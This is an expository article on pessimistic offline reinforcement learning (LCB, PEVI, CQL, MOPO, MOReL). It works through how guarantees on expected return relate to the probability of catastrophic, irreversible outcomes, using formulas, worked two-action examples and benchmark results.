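# Pessimism about expected return and the avoidance of catastrophe in reinforcement learning

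## The two design goals and the terms needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and then faces a new situation. Over many rounds it searches for a way of acting that earns a lot of reward. In its classic form the agent learns by trial and error, which is acceptable in a video game but much less so in a hospital or on a road. Much research therefore concerns agents that cannot experiment freely or must not make certain mistakes even once.

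Researchers mean two different things by caution in a reinforcement learning agent. Some want to prevent poor average performance caused by the agent's ignorance, while others want to keep the agent from taking irreversible actions. A method built for the first purpose only sometimes serves the second, but this is easy to miss because the two groups share a vocabulary and sometimes even a formula. Explaining the specific reasons why a method can serve both purposes requires some terminology.

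### States, policies and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (descriptions of the current situation), actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a patient's stay in intensive care or a single car journey.

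The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects in one episode. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which counts as 0.86 when γ = 0.99. With the same γ, an injury 500 steps away counts less than one percent as much as the same injury now, which matters if the worst consequences of a decision come late.

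The environment is often random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. The standard objective is the expected return, which is the average over all these episodes. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the expected return from that point on. Expected return does not measure how much returns vary. A policy that always earns 10 has the same expected return as one that earns 20 or 0 with equal probability, so an agent that maximizes expected return has no reason to prefer either.

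### Why untried actions look too good

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results and cannot run new trials. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of health care, where the data record the treatments physicians chose for real patients, and a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat anyone. To do better than the physicians, the policy must sometimes act differently from them, so the learner has to estimate the results of actions that the data may barely contain. A dataset's coverage of a policy is how well it includes the states and actions that the policy would visit.

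Poor coverage makes the estimates noisy, and because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to overestimate the value of the action it picks. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal chance. The errors average out to zero, but the highest estimate is 7 unless all ten are too low, which happens about once in a thousand times. The learner will therefore almost always expect 7 and get 5.

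The error then spreads. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the current table or network of estimates, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, including those that nobody ever tried. If the estimate for one of these actions is too high, the overestimate passes to the state before s′, and from there to the one before that.

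Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying mistake extrapolation error and demonstrated its effects on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one had produced the data by acting. The other did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another test, the data came from a trained expert, which should have made learning easier. The agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

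An agent that can experiment usually corrects this error. It tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than estimated and lowers its estimate, so a little optimism even helps it explore. An agent trained offline can't make this correction because it can't try the action. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which the return first rises with training and then collapses, while the estimated values keep growing. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, so it is not ordinary overfitting.

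The common remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest cautious estimate of expected return. Many methods use a lower confidence bound (LCB), an estimate of value minus a penalty that is larger where data are scarcer. The learner is still estimating an average, though cautiously.

### Ignorance and chance

Pessimism of this kind accounts for one type of uncertainty and can leave out another. Uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and aleatoric if it comes from chance in the environment. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could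 look up only the word's meaning.

The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap when the learner sees one feature of each point but separate cleanly when it sees a second, so the apparent chance came from a missing measurement. Likewise, a driving policy that cannot observe brake wear has to treat a brake failure once in a thousand stops as chance. With a wear sensor, it might be able to predict many of those failures. For a given set of states, however, the distinction is clear enough to use.

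In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) give an example in which the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different choices. Each episode is a single step, and the action is a number on a line. Ordinary value estimates favour the action 1, which lies outside the data, because the model overestimates its value. Among the actions the data cover, 0.4 has the best average outcome. But outcomes at 0.4 vary widely, and when Rigter and colleagues score each action by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, −0.35 scores higher than 0.4. A pessimistic learner would move from 1 to 0.4, which corrects for the lack of data. Moving further to −0.35 requires a different objective, because 0.4 is better on average and more data would confirm that.

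### High return and irreparable harm

The first design goal is a high expected return despite scarce data or an inexact model. Most researchers in offline reinforcement learning pursue it, as do those who work on robust Markov decision processes, where the agent plans for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) aim to learn a policy that maximizes expected cumulative reward. They measure success by suboptimality, which is the expected return of a comparator policy minus that of the learned policy. Their comparator is the best possible policy; other authors often use the best policy that the data cover. A suboptimality near zero means that the learned policy does about as well as its comparator on average, but it does not show how often either policy ends in disaster.

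The second goal is a very low probability of irreparable harm, even if that lowers return. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can repair, and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Here too, a catastrophe is an outcome that later good performance cannot repair, so a large loss that an agent can earn back does not qualify. The catastrophe rate is the probability of such an outcome per episode, per decision or per hour. The unit matters because risk accumulates. A rate of one in a thousand per decision gives a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand independent decisions.

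Plaut and colleagues criticize nearly all of learning theory for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. This assumption shows in the usual measure of performance, regret, which is the total reward an agent loses relative to a reference policy while it learns. The ordinary aim is for regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step approaches zero, although the total may grow without limit. This aim is sensible when each error loses a little reward, but strange when the errors are deaths. For the task of avoiding catastrophe alone, Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to approach zero as the time horizon lengthens. Their agent can consult a mentor, a trusted human or policy that chooses an action when asked.

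Both groups tend to motivate their work with medicine and driving, and both call the result safe or conservative. The words do not always refer to the same thing:

- In offline learning, "safe" can refer to the training. Nobody gets hurt while an algorithm reads old records. What the finished policy does to the next patient is another matter.
- "Conservative" often describes the numbers. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method, has its name, as Murphy explains, because it counters the optimism of ordinary Q-learning by pushing down the values of actions that the new policy favours relative to those in the data.
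- "Safe" can also appear where the main technical obstacle is a wrong value estimate. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) names as the key challenge of offline learning the difficulty of valuing actions absent from historic data, which leads to policies that exploit value that does not exist.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same words to an agent's behavior. They want an advanced agent to be wary of new sequences of actions and to avoid kinds of failure its designers didn't think to list. Under an assumption about the models the agent considers, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a given class to happen for the first time. Their agent also maximizes a cautious estimate of expected return, by taking the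 worst case over the most probable models of its world. Pessimism about return is therefore related to avoiding catastrophe, since both goals can involve the same kind of calculation, but the guarantee depends on what else the designers assume.

### A safe action and a risky one

A decision problem with only two actions is enough to separate the two goals. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.8. The risky action gives a reward of 1, except that with probability 0.001 it causes a failure, which is a catastrophe in the sense above. Which action has the higher expected return depends on the reward the designer assigns to failure.

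| Action | Catastrophe rate per decision | Expected return if failure counts as 0 | Expected return if failure counts as −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

If failure scores 0, the risky action has an expected return of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, well above the alternative's. If failure scores −1000, the expected return drops to 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, below the alternative's. The physical facts, including the catastrophe rate, are the same in both columns.

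Convention can lead a designer to give a breakdown a value of zero, even if they would never choose that value deliberately. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves, and in the usual set-up, which Murphy describes, it gives a reward of 0 from then on. If the designer ends the episode when the machine breaks and adds nothing else, the agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected. In a one-step problem, that is a loss of 1, once in a thousand times.

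Suboptimality also depends on the value assigned to failure. If failure counts as 0, the best policy always takes the risky action, and a policy that always plays safe has a suboptimality of 0.199 even though it never causes a catastrophe. If failure counts as −1000, the safe policy is better, and always taking the risky action has a suboptimality of 0.801.

Suppose the agent knows every payoff and knows that the probability of failure is exactly 0.001. All the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so a penalty for scarce data is zero, and a set of plausible models contains only the true one. An agent that maximizes expected return, with failure valued at 0, will still take the risky action every time. An agent with little data on the risky action might avoid it at first out of pessimism, but as data accumulate and the estimated probability of success approaches 0.999, that reason for avoiding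 it disappears.

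## How offline learners maximize a lower bound on return

In the two-action problem above, the penalty for scarce data was zero because the agent knew the odds. When the agent doesn't know them, the penalty can determine which action it takes. This is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses to introduce pessimism.

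Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while another has a true average of 0 and appears once. Single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the observed averages have standard errors of 0.1 and 1. A learner that picks the higher observed average picks the wrong action about 31 percent of the time. If it first subtracts two standard errors from each average, it is wrong about 1 percent of the time. With ten such rare actions instead of one, the figures rise to about 97 and 10 percent, so the penalty should grow with the number of actions. In the lower confidence bound rule that Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, reproduce, the penalty is proportional to

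√( log(SA/δ) / n(s, a) )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of times the data contain action a in state s, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one bound fails.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of decisions with an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. An episode has H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. PEVI works backwards from the end, because the value of an action depends on what can still happen after it. It sets the value after the last step to zero and then, for each step h from H down to 1, does the following:

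1. Estimate the Bellman backup of every action, which is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. In a small problem, this is an average over the times the data contain that action in that state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γₕ(s, a).
3. Truncate the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the least and the most that the remaining steps can pay. Call this Q̂ₕ(s, a).
4. Act greedily, which means that the policy takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.
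5. Store that highest number as the value V̂ₕ(s) of the state, and move back one step.

In a two-step example, the learner subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from the estimated value of an action with n records. At the last step, one action has 100 records with an average reward of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Another has a single record with a reward of 0.8, so it scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which truncation raises to 0. The policy takes the first action, which gives the state an estimated value of 0.5. An earlier action that always leads to this state has 25 records and an average reward of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without penalties, the learner would have relied on the single record of 0.8 and expected a return of 1.1.

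PEVI's guarantee depends on the penalty being large enough. Jin and colleagues call Γ an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup is within Γₕ(s, a) of the true one for every state, action and step at once. They give a formula for such a penalty when rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. In a small table of states and actions, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), where β grows with the length of the episode and the number of features. PEVI subtracts this quantity from its estimates, while many online agents add it to theirs to encourage exploration.

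### Three sources of suboptimality

To see what the penalty achieves, write ιₕ(s, a) for the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ minus the estimate Q̂ₕ(s, a). It is positive where the learner underestimates. Jin and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of the learned policy is exactly the sum of three parts:

- **Spurious correlation** is minus the sum of the errors ιₕ that the learned policy meets on average. The policy tends to seek out actions that luck made look good, as the unpenalized learner did in the bandit.
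- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the sum of the errors ιₕ that the comparator policy meets on average. The comparator doesn't depend on the data, so there is no such selection effect, but the errors remain because the data are finite.
- **Optimization error** measures how much better the comparator's actions look than the learned policy's, according to the learner's own estimates. For a greedy policy it is never positive.

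Pessimism removes the harm from spurious correlation in three lines. Write B for the true backup and B̂ for its estimate:

Q̂ = B̂ − Γ, by construction

B̂ ≤ B + Γ, because the penalty is large enough

Q̂ ≤ B, so ι ≥ 0 everywhere

Truncation doesn't change the conclusion, since the true backup is never below zero. If no ι is negative, minus their sum cannot be positive, and spurious correlation adds nothing to suboptimality. What remains is the intrinsic uncertainty. An estimate can be too low by Γ through bad luck and by another Γ through the penalty, so ι is at most 2Γ. The result is the bound

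V(π⋆; s₁) − V(π̂; s₁) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) | π⋆, s₁ ]

The left side is the suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ relative to the comparator π⋆, starting from state s₁. The right side sums over steps h = 1 to H, where sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step h, and E is the average over episodes in which the comparator acts in the real environment. In the two-step example, the penalties along the chosen path add up to 0.3, so the bound against a comparator that follows the same path is 0.6.

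Only the states and actions that the comparator policy visits affect the bound, so a dataset can contain almost nothing about thousands of bad actions without weakening the guarantee, provided it contains enough about the good ones. Jin and colleagues prove that when the comparator is the optimal policy, no algorithm can have a better worst-case bound in linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

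Other methods can have a similar guarantee without following PEVI's steps. Li and colleagues split the suboptimality of any policy that maximizes an estimate V̂ as follows:

[V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The learned policy π̂ has the highest estimate, so V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂) is at most zero. If V̂ never exceeds the true value, V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) is also at most zero. The return of π̂ therefore falls short of the return of π⋆ by at most V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆), the amount by which the learner underestimates π⋆. The comparator π⋆ need not be optimal. If the data don't cover the optimal policy, that policy's large penalties make the bound against it useless, but π̂ must still do nearly as well as the best policy whose penalties are small.

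A learner that treats its estimates from the data as accurate has a much weaker guarantee. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show that its bound includes the largest uncertainty about any policy, because a single badly overestimated policy can lead it to choose wrongly. They expect real tasks to come close to this worst case because bad policies greatly outnumber good ones and most have too little data for a reliable estimate. A policy that looks best because of an estimation error is therefore probably a bad one.

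### Luck in the data and luck in the episode

The guarantee involves two easily confused kinds of probability. The values V are averages over episodes, which vary with how a patient responds or what the traffic does. The probability 1 − ξ is over the datasets the learner could have received.

Suppose that ξ is 0.05 and that a hundred hospitals each train a policy on their own records. On average, the bound will hold for at least 95 of them, limiting how far the average outcome at each falls below the comparator's. At the others, the average outcome may fall further. The 5 percent is the maximum expected share of hospitals where the bound fails, not the share of patients who do badly at any hospital.

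More data shrink the penalties and can allow a smaller ξ, but they do not make a fixed policy's returns vary less between episodes. If a comparator always earns 10 and a learned policy earns 10 except once in a thousand episodes, when it earns 0, the suboptimality is 0.01. A bound of 0.01 would hold for every dataset that produced this policy, even though the policy fails once in a thousand episodes. Getting a catastrophe rate from such a bound also requires knowing how much a catastrophe reduces the return.

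### How practical methods imitate the penalty

PEVI's penalty is simple to compute when the states fit in a table, because one can count how often each action occurred in each state. When the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, almost every state is new, so the learner needs a substitute for the count.

Buckman and colleagues divide the substitutes into two families. Uncertainty-aware methods, such as PEVI, estimate the error for each state and action and subtract it. Proximal methods penalize a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the policy that collected the data. Buckman and colleagues show that the proximal penalty follows from the uncertainty-aware one if the designer assumes the largest conceivable uncertainty everywhere. Because that assumption ignores the amount of data, the penalty does not shrink as data accumulates, and a proximal learner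 can miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the learner just imitates the policy that collected the data. In 2020 they still regarded proximal methods as the only theoretically motivated option for neural networks, because they knew of no better uncertainty estimate that worked with neural networks.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL).** Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty. An extra term in the training loss pushes down the values of the actions that the new policy favours. In a table, each update then subtracts

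α · ( π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, π_D(a|s) is the corresponding frequency in the data, and α sets the strength. Suppose the new policy takes an action 80 percent of the time that the data contain 10 percent of the time. Its value drops by 7α. The other action, which has gone from 90 to 20 percent, gains about 0.78α. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the value falls by about 5.4α.

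CQL's lower bound therefore applies to the policy's average value in each state. It may not hold for each action, and CQL can overestimate the value of an action that is common in the data. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability over datasets, the new policy's expected return is at most a small amount ζ below that of the policy that collected the data. The literature calls this safe policy improvement, where "safe" again refers to an average. Buckman and colleagues count CQL in the proximal family, which fits CQL's formula because the formula depends on a ratio of frequencies and not on the number of records.

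*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) first learns a model that predicts the next state, then trains a policy inside it on a penalized reward, r(s, a) − λu(s, a). If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and λ is large enough, a policy's expected return in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real expected return. The learned policy's real expected return is then at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times that other policy's total expected u. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in PEVI.

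The implementation doesn't meet the condition on u. Yu and colleagues train several models and set u to the largest spread that any of them predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. They wanted the estimate to include both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so an action with an unpredictable next state keeps a penalty however often it appears in the data, unlike in PEVI. But the penalty depends on how widely the next states vary, not on how bad they are, so an action that predictably leads to disaster would incur little penalty.

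*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a sharp boundary. It classifies a state-action pair as known if the learned model is guaranteed to be accurate there, and as unknown otherwise. In the model, any unknown action leads to an added absorbing state called HALT, which gives a large negative reward at every step. The practical version, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, trains several models and treats an action as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Because HALT penalizes only ignorance, an action that the data clearly show to be fatal counts as known and keeps its ordinary reward.

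With plenty of data, MOReL's bound on suboptimality depends mainly on the average of γᵀ, where T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown action. Because of discounting, this average is close to zero if that action comes late. MOReL can therefore be guaranteed to perform almost as well as a policy that is certain to leave the known region eventually. Yu and colleagues consider MOPO's gradual penalty an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

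### The first experiments

The 2020 papers tested these methods mainly on simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" datasets come from one partly trained policy, and the "mixed" ones contain everything an agent recorded while it learned.

| Dataset | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 44.4 | 42.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 28.0 |
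| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 17.8 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 26.7 | 39.0 |

MOPO did better on the varied data, from which it could learn a useful model, and CQL did as well or better on the narrow data. The scores are averages over only six training runs for MOPO and four for CQL, and MOPO's scores sometimes varied widely between runs. Kidambi and colleagues reported the best result to date in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset.

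Two other experiments tested the theory more directly. Kumar and colleagues compared the return that CQL predicted for its own policy with the policy's actual return. The prediction was a lower bound on all three tasks, while the comparison methods tended to overestimate. Yu and colleagues trained MOPO to make a simulated cheetah jump, using records of it running. MOPO achieved an average return of about 4,017, against 1,809 for the best episode in the data. A pessimistic learner can therefore do much better than the behavior in its data if it estimates that its model's error is small for the new behavior.

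As Buckman and colleagues had predicted, the uncertainty-aware learner approached the optimum in a small gridworld as data grew, while the proximal learner fell short. Their results on simplified Atari games were less clear. In Freeway, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, although a learner with no pessimism did almost perfectly on some of the datasets.

### How much data the guarantees need

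Theorists judge these methods mostly by sample complexity, the amount of data a learner needs to come within a given distance ε of its comparator's expected return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) is a survey mainly about sample complexity. It shows why the measure matters with a simple method that evaluates a new policy by reweighting recorded episodes according to how likely the new policy was to produce them. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random, the amount of data required by the method's guarantee doubles with every step, which is a factor of about a million over 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each state avoid this growth because many different sequences of actions pass through the same states.

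The main quantity for such methods is a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often the comparator visits a state and action and how often the data-collecting policy does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with showing that a finite C for the optimal policy is enough to learn a nearly optimal one. Earlier theory had required good coverage of every policy. The data needed grow in proportion to C and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall, so halving ε takes four times as much data. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the best achievable sample complexity is now settled for methods that learn a model of the environment.

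Much of the work since 2025 studies what happens when the assumptions change. Jiang and Xie stress that a neural network able to represent the correct value function may still fail to learn it. A common stronger assumption, Bellman completeness, is that the network can also represent the backup of every function it might produce during learning. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) deals with data in which something unrecorded influenced both the decisions and their results, as when a doctor reacts to how a patient looks. PEVI's proof assumes that this doesn't happen. The 2026 proof splits suboptimality much as Li and colleagues do, but it has an extra term for the learned policy, and choosing the worst plausible case doesn't remove that term.

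*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also questions pessimism itself. It proposes maximizing the average return over the models that fit the data, instead of the return in the worst of them. It supports this with a constructed problem in which two plausible models favour opposite actions. The policy with the best worst-case return hedges between them, so it loses return in whichever model is true.

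*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) keeps the penalty but applies it to a chosen measure of risk, which need not be expected return. For problems with a single decision, the method estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy, then maximizes a lower bound on the chosen measure. As in PEVI, the suboptimality depends only on how well the data support estimates for the optimal policy, which here is the best policy by that measure. A designer can therefore be cautious about scarce data without maximizing expected return.

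## What a return guarantee implies about the probability of catastrophe

A bound on suboptimality also limits the catastrophe rate, provided the designer decides how much a catastrophe costs. Let the return of an episode be its task reward, meaning whatever the agent earns for doing its job, minus a cost C if a catastrophe occurs. A policy π with average task reward T(π) and catastrophe rate p per episode then has the expected return

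V(π) = T(π) − C · p

Suppose the comparator policy π⋆ never causes a catastrophe, so that V(π⋆) = T(π⋆), and the learned policy π̂ has a suboptimality of at most e. Then

T(π⋆) − T(π̂) + C · p ≤ e

C · p ≤ e + T(π̂) − T(π⋆) ≤ e + G

p ≤ (e + G) / C

Here G is the most task reward that the learned policy could gain over the comparator. The bound includes G because extra task reward can offset catastrophes in the expected return. If the comparator is a careful driver who often arrives late, a policy that always arrives early can crash occasionally and still match the driver's expected return.

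In the two-action problem with failure valued at −1000, C is 1000 and the safe action is the comparator. Always taking the risky action has a suboptimality of 0.801 and gains 0.199 in task reward, so the formula gives (0.801 + 0.199)/1000 = 0.001, which equals the catastrophe rate. The conversion itself is therefore exact, but in practice the bound is loose because nobody knows e and G precisely.

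If the comparator causes catastrophes at a rate p₀, the same steps give p ≤ p₀ + (e + G)/C. For example, if a policy learns from surgeons and their practice is the comparator, its catastrophe rate can be as high as theirs plus (e + G)/C.

The bound on e also fails for a fraction ξ of the datasets the learner could have received, and p has no limit on those datasets. Averaged over datasets, the catastrophe rate is therefore at most (e + G)/C + ξ. A designer who wants a rate near one in a million can't leave ξ at 0.05. Typical penalties grow with the square root of log(1/ξ), so lowering ξ from 0.05 to one in a million only roughly doubles them.

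### Why a higher cost stops helping

With e fixed, a designer could make the bound on p as small as desired by raising C. But e grows with C, because a penalty has to cover the largest error that an estimate could plausibly contain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how. If n independent outcomes all lie within a range of width R, their average is within

R · √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

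of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. PEVI's penalty likewise grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is the range of the return when every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the task reward has a range of H, a catastrophe of cost C widens the range of returns to H + C. The suboptimality bound then has the form

e = k(H + C)/√n

where n is the number of records of the comparator's actions and k collects everything else, such as the confidence level. Substituting this into the conversion gives

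p ≤ k/√n + (kH/√n + G)/C

Raising C shrinks only the second part of the bound, so the bound cannot fall below k/√n. When k = 1, a bound of one in a thousand requires at least a million records, and a bound of one in a million requires at least a trillion.

The published theorems have the same rate. Jin and colleagues prove that PEVI's suboptimality shrinks as 1/√K when K recorded episodes cover the optimal policy well. For bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad and colleagues, bounds the LCB rule's suboptimality by a quantity proportional to √(κ log(2N|A|)/N), where N is the number of records, |A| is the number of actions, and κ is the coverage coefficient. It also proves that when κ is 2 or more, no algorithm can guarantee suboptimality of lower order than √(κ/N) across all such problems.

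Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) find in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this worst-case rate doesn't require pessimism. They compare rules that subtract a penalty from each action's average, rules that add a bonus of the same size, and the rule that does neither. Apart from logarithmic factors, all of them achieve the best possible worst-case rate, 1/√n, where n is now the smallest number of records for any action.

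The cost C is easy to overlook in these theorems because they usually assume rewards between 0 and 1, as Buckman and colleagues do "without loss of generality". Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how large an error looks. If failure is rescaled to 0 and the risky action's success to 1, the safe action is worth 0.9998. Always taking the risky action then has a suboptimality of 0.0008, which looks negligible even though the action causes a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions.

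### When the bound shrinks as 1/n

The lower bounds come from the hardest problems, in which outcomes vary a lot. A comparator that never causes a catastrophe has returns that vary much less, and a learner can take advantage of this if its penalty depends on the variance in the data as well as on the range. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use the penalty

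2 · √(vL/n) + 14RL/n

Here v is the estimated variance of the reward plus the value of the next state, R is the range of returns, and L is a logarithmic factor that includes the confidence level. If outcomes never vary, v is zero and the penalty shrinks as 1/n. Yin and Wang prove that the main term of the suboptimality depends on the variance along the optimal policy's path, and that in fully deterministic systems the whole bound shrinks as 1/n.

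If the optimal policy never causes a catastrophe, C affects only the range term. Writing σ for the typical standard deviation of its outcomes, the bound has the form

e = kσ/√n + k′(H + C)/n

After division by C, the term with σ shrinks toward zero as C grows, and the bound on p approaches k′/n. This holds even if the comparator's task reward varies, as long as the comparator has no catastrophes. With k′ = 1, a million records could support a bound of one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

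*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves a similar result for large state spaces, with explicit constants. Its algorithm learns the whole distribution of future costs but still chooses the policy by a pessimistic estimate of the average. The total cost of an episode must lie between 0 and 1. If a designer gives a catastrophe a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, expected cost is the catastrophe rate itself, and the theorem becomes

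p ≤ p₀ + 9H√(κp₀β/N) + 30H²κβ/N

where H is the number of steps, N the number of records for each step, and β a logarithmic factor that grows with the number of policies and cost models considered. If the comparator's rate p₀ is zero, only the last term remains. For a single decision with κ = 2 and β = 10, it equals 600/N, so a bound of one in a thousand takes 600,000 records. With ten steps, it takes a hundred times as many for each step. An agent with this cost function would also have no reason to do its job, since only catastrophes count.

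*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) sharpens the result by replacing the comparator's average cost in the leading term with the variance of its cost. The faster rate then also holds when the comparator's cost is large but predictable. These guarantees require a set of candidate models that can represent the distribution of future costs at every stage of learning, and the pessimistic search is computationally hard even when all the states fit in a table. The paper's experiments test an optimistic online method for single decisions, not the offline algorithm.

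A learner that judges an action by its n recorded outcomes can't guarantee a failure probability much below 1/n. If the action fails with a probability far below 1/n, those records probably contain no failures.

### Five hundred records of each action

The two-action problem shows what the bounds do not rule out when data are limited. Failure is again worth −1000, so the safe action is better. If the dataset contains 500 records of each action, the probability that none of the risky records is a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.606.

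In that case the risky action has an observed average of 1 and the safe action has one of 0.8. Returns can range from −1000 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality at 95 percent gives each action a penalty of

1001 · √( log(40) / 1000 ) ≈ 60.8

The penalty depends only on the range and the count, so the safe action gets the same penalty as the risky one, even though the safe action's reward never varies. The lower confidence bounds are about −60.0 for the safe action and −59.8 for the risky one. Because the penalties cancel, LCB picks the risky action, as a learner with no pessimism would. Xiao and colleagues note that this happens whenever the counts are equal.

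Now suppose the data contain 504 safe records, still with 500 risky ones and no failure. The safe action's penalty falls to about 60.56, which raises its lower bound just above the risky action's, so LCB picks the safe action. With 503 safe records, LCB would still pick the risky action. The table also includes an optimistic rule that adds the penalty where LCB subtracts it.

| Safe records | Risky records, no failures | Highest average | Pessimistic rule (LCB) | Optimistic rule |
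|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| 504 | 500 | Risky | Safe | Risky |
| 500 | 504 | Risky | Risky | Safe |

Four extra records of the risky action are enough to make the optimistic rule choose the safe action and the pessimistic rule choose the risky one. Neither rule has detected any danger, since the records and every choice in the table would be the same if the risky action were replaced by a harmless one that always pays 1. Xiao and colleagues still see a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many actions, because it then does better than optimism on most of their problems. With two actions, they find that each is equally likely to do better.

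The number of records for each action matters more when failure is worse. If failure is worth −10,000, one extra record changes the penalty by about 0.6, three times the difference between the observed averages. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* describes how LCB, as the penalty's weight grows, turns into a rule that picks the action with the most records. This rule is safe if the people who produced the data mostly acted safely.

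PEVI's theorem holds whichever action LCB picks. With 500 records, it bounds the suboptimality relative to the safe action at about 121.6, which is twice the safe action's penalty. The actual suboptimality is 0.801 if LCB picks the risky action and 0 if it picks the safe one. The conversion gives a catastrophe rate of at most (121.6 + 0.2)/1000, or about 12 percent per decision. This limit is correct but over a hundred times the risky action's actual rate, so it can't rule that action out.

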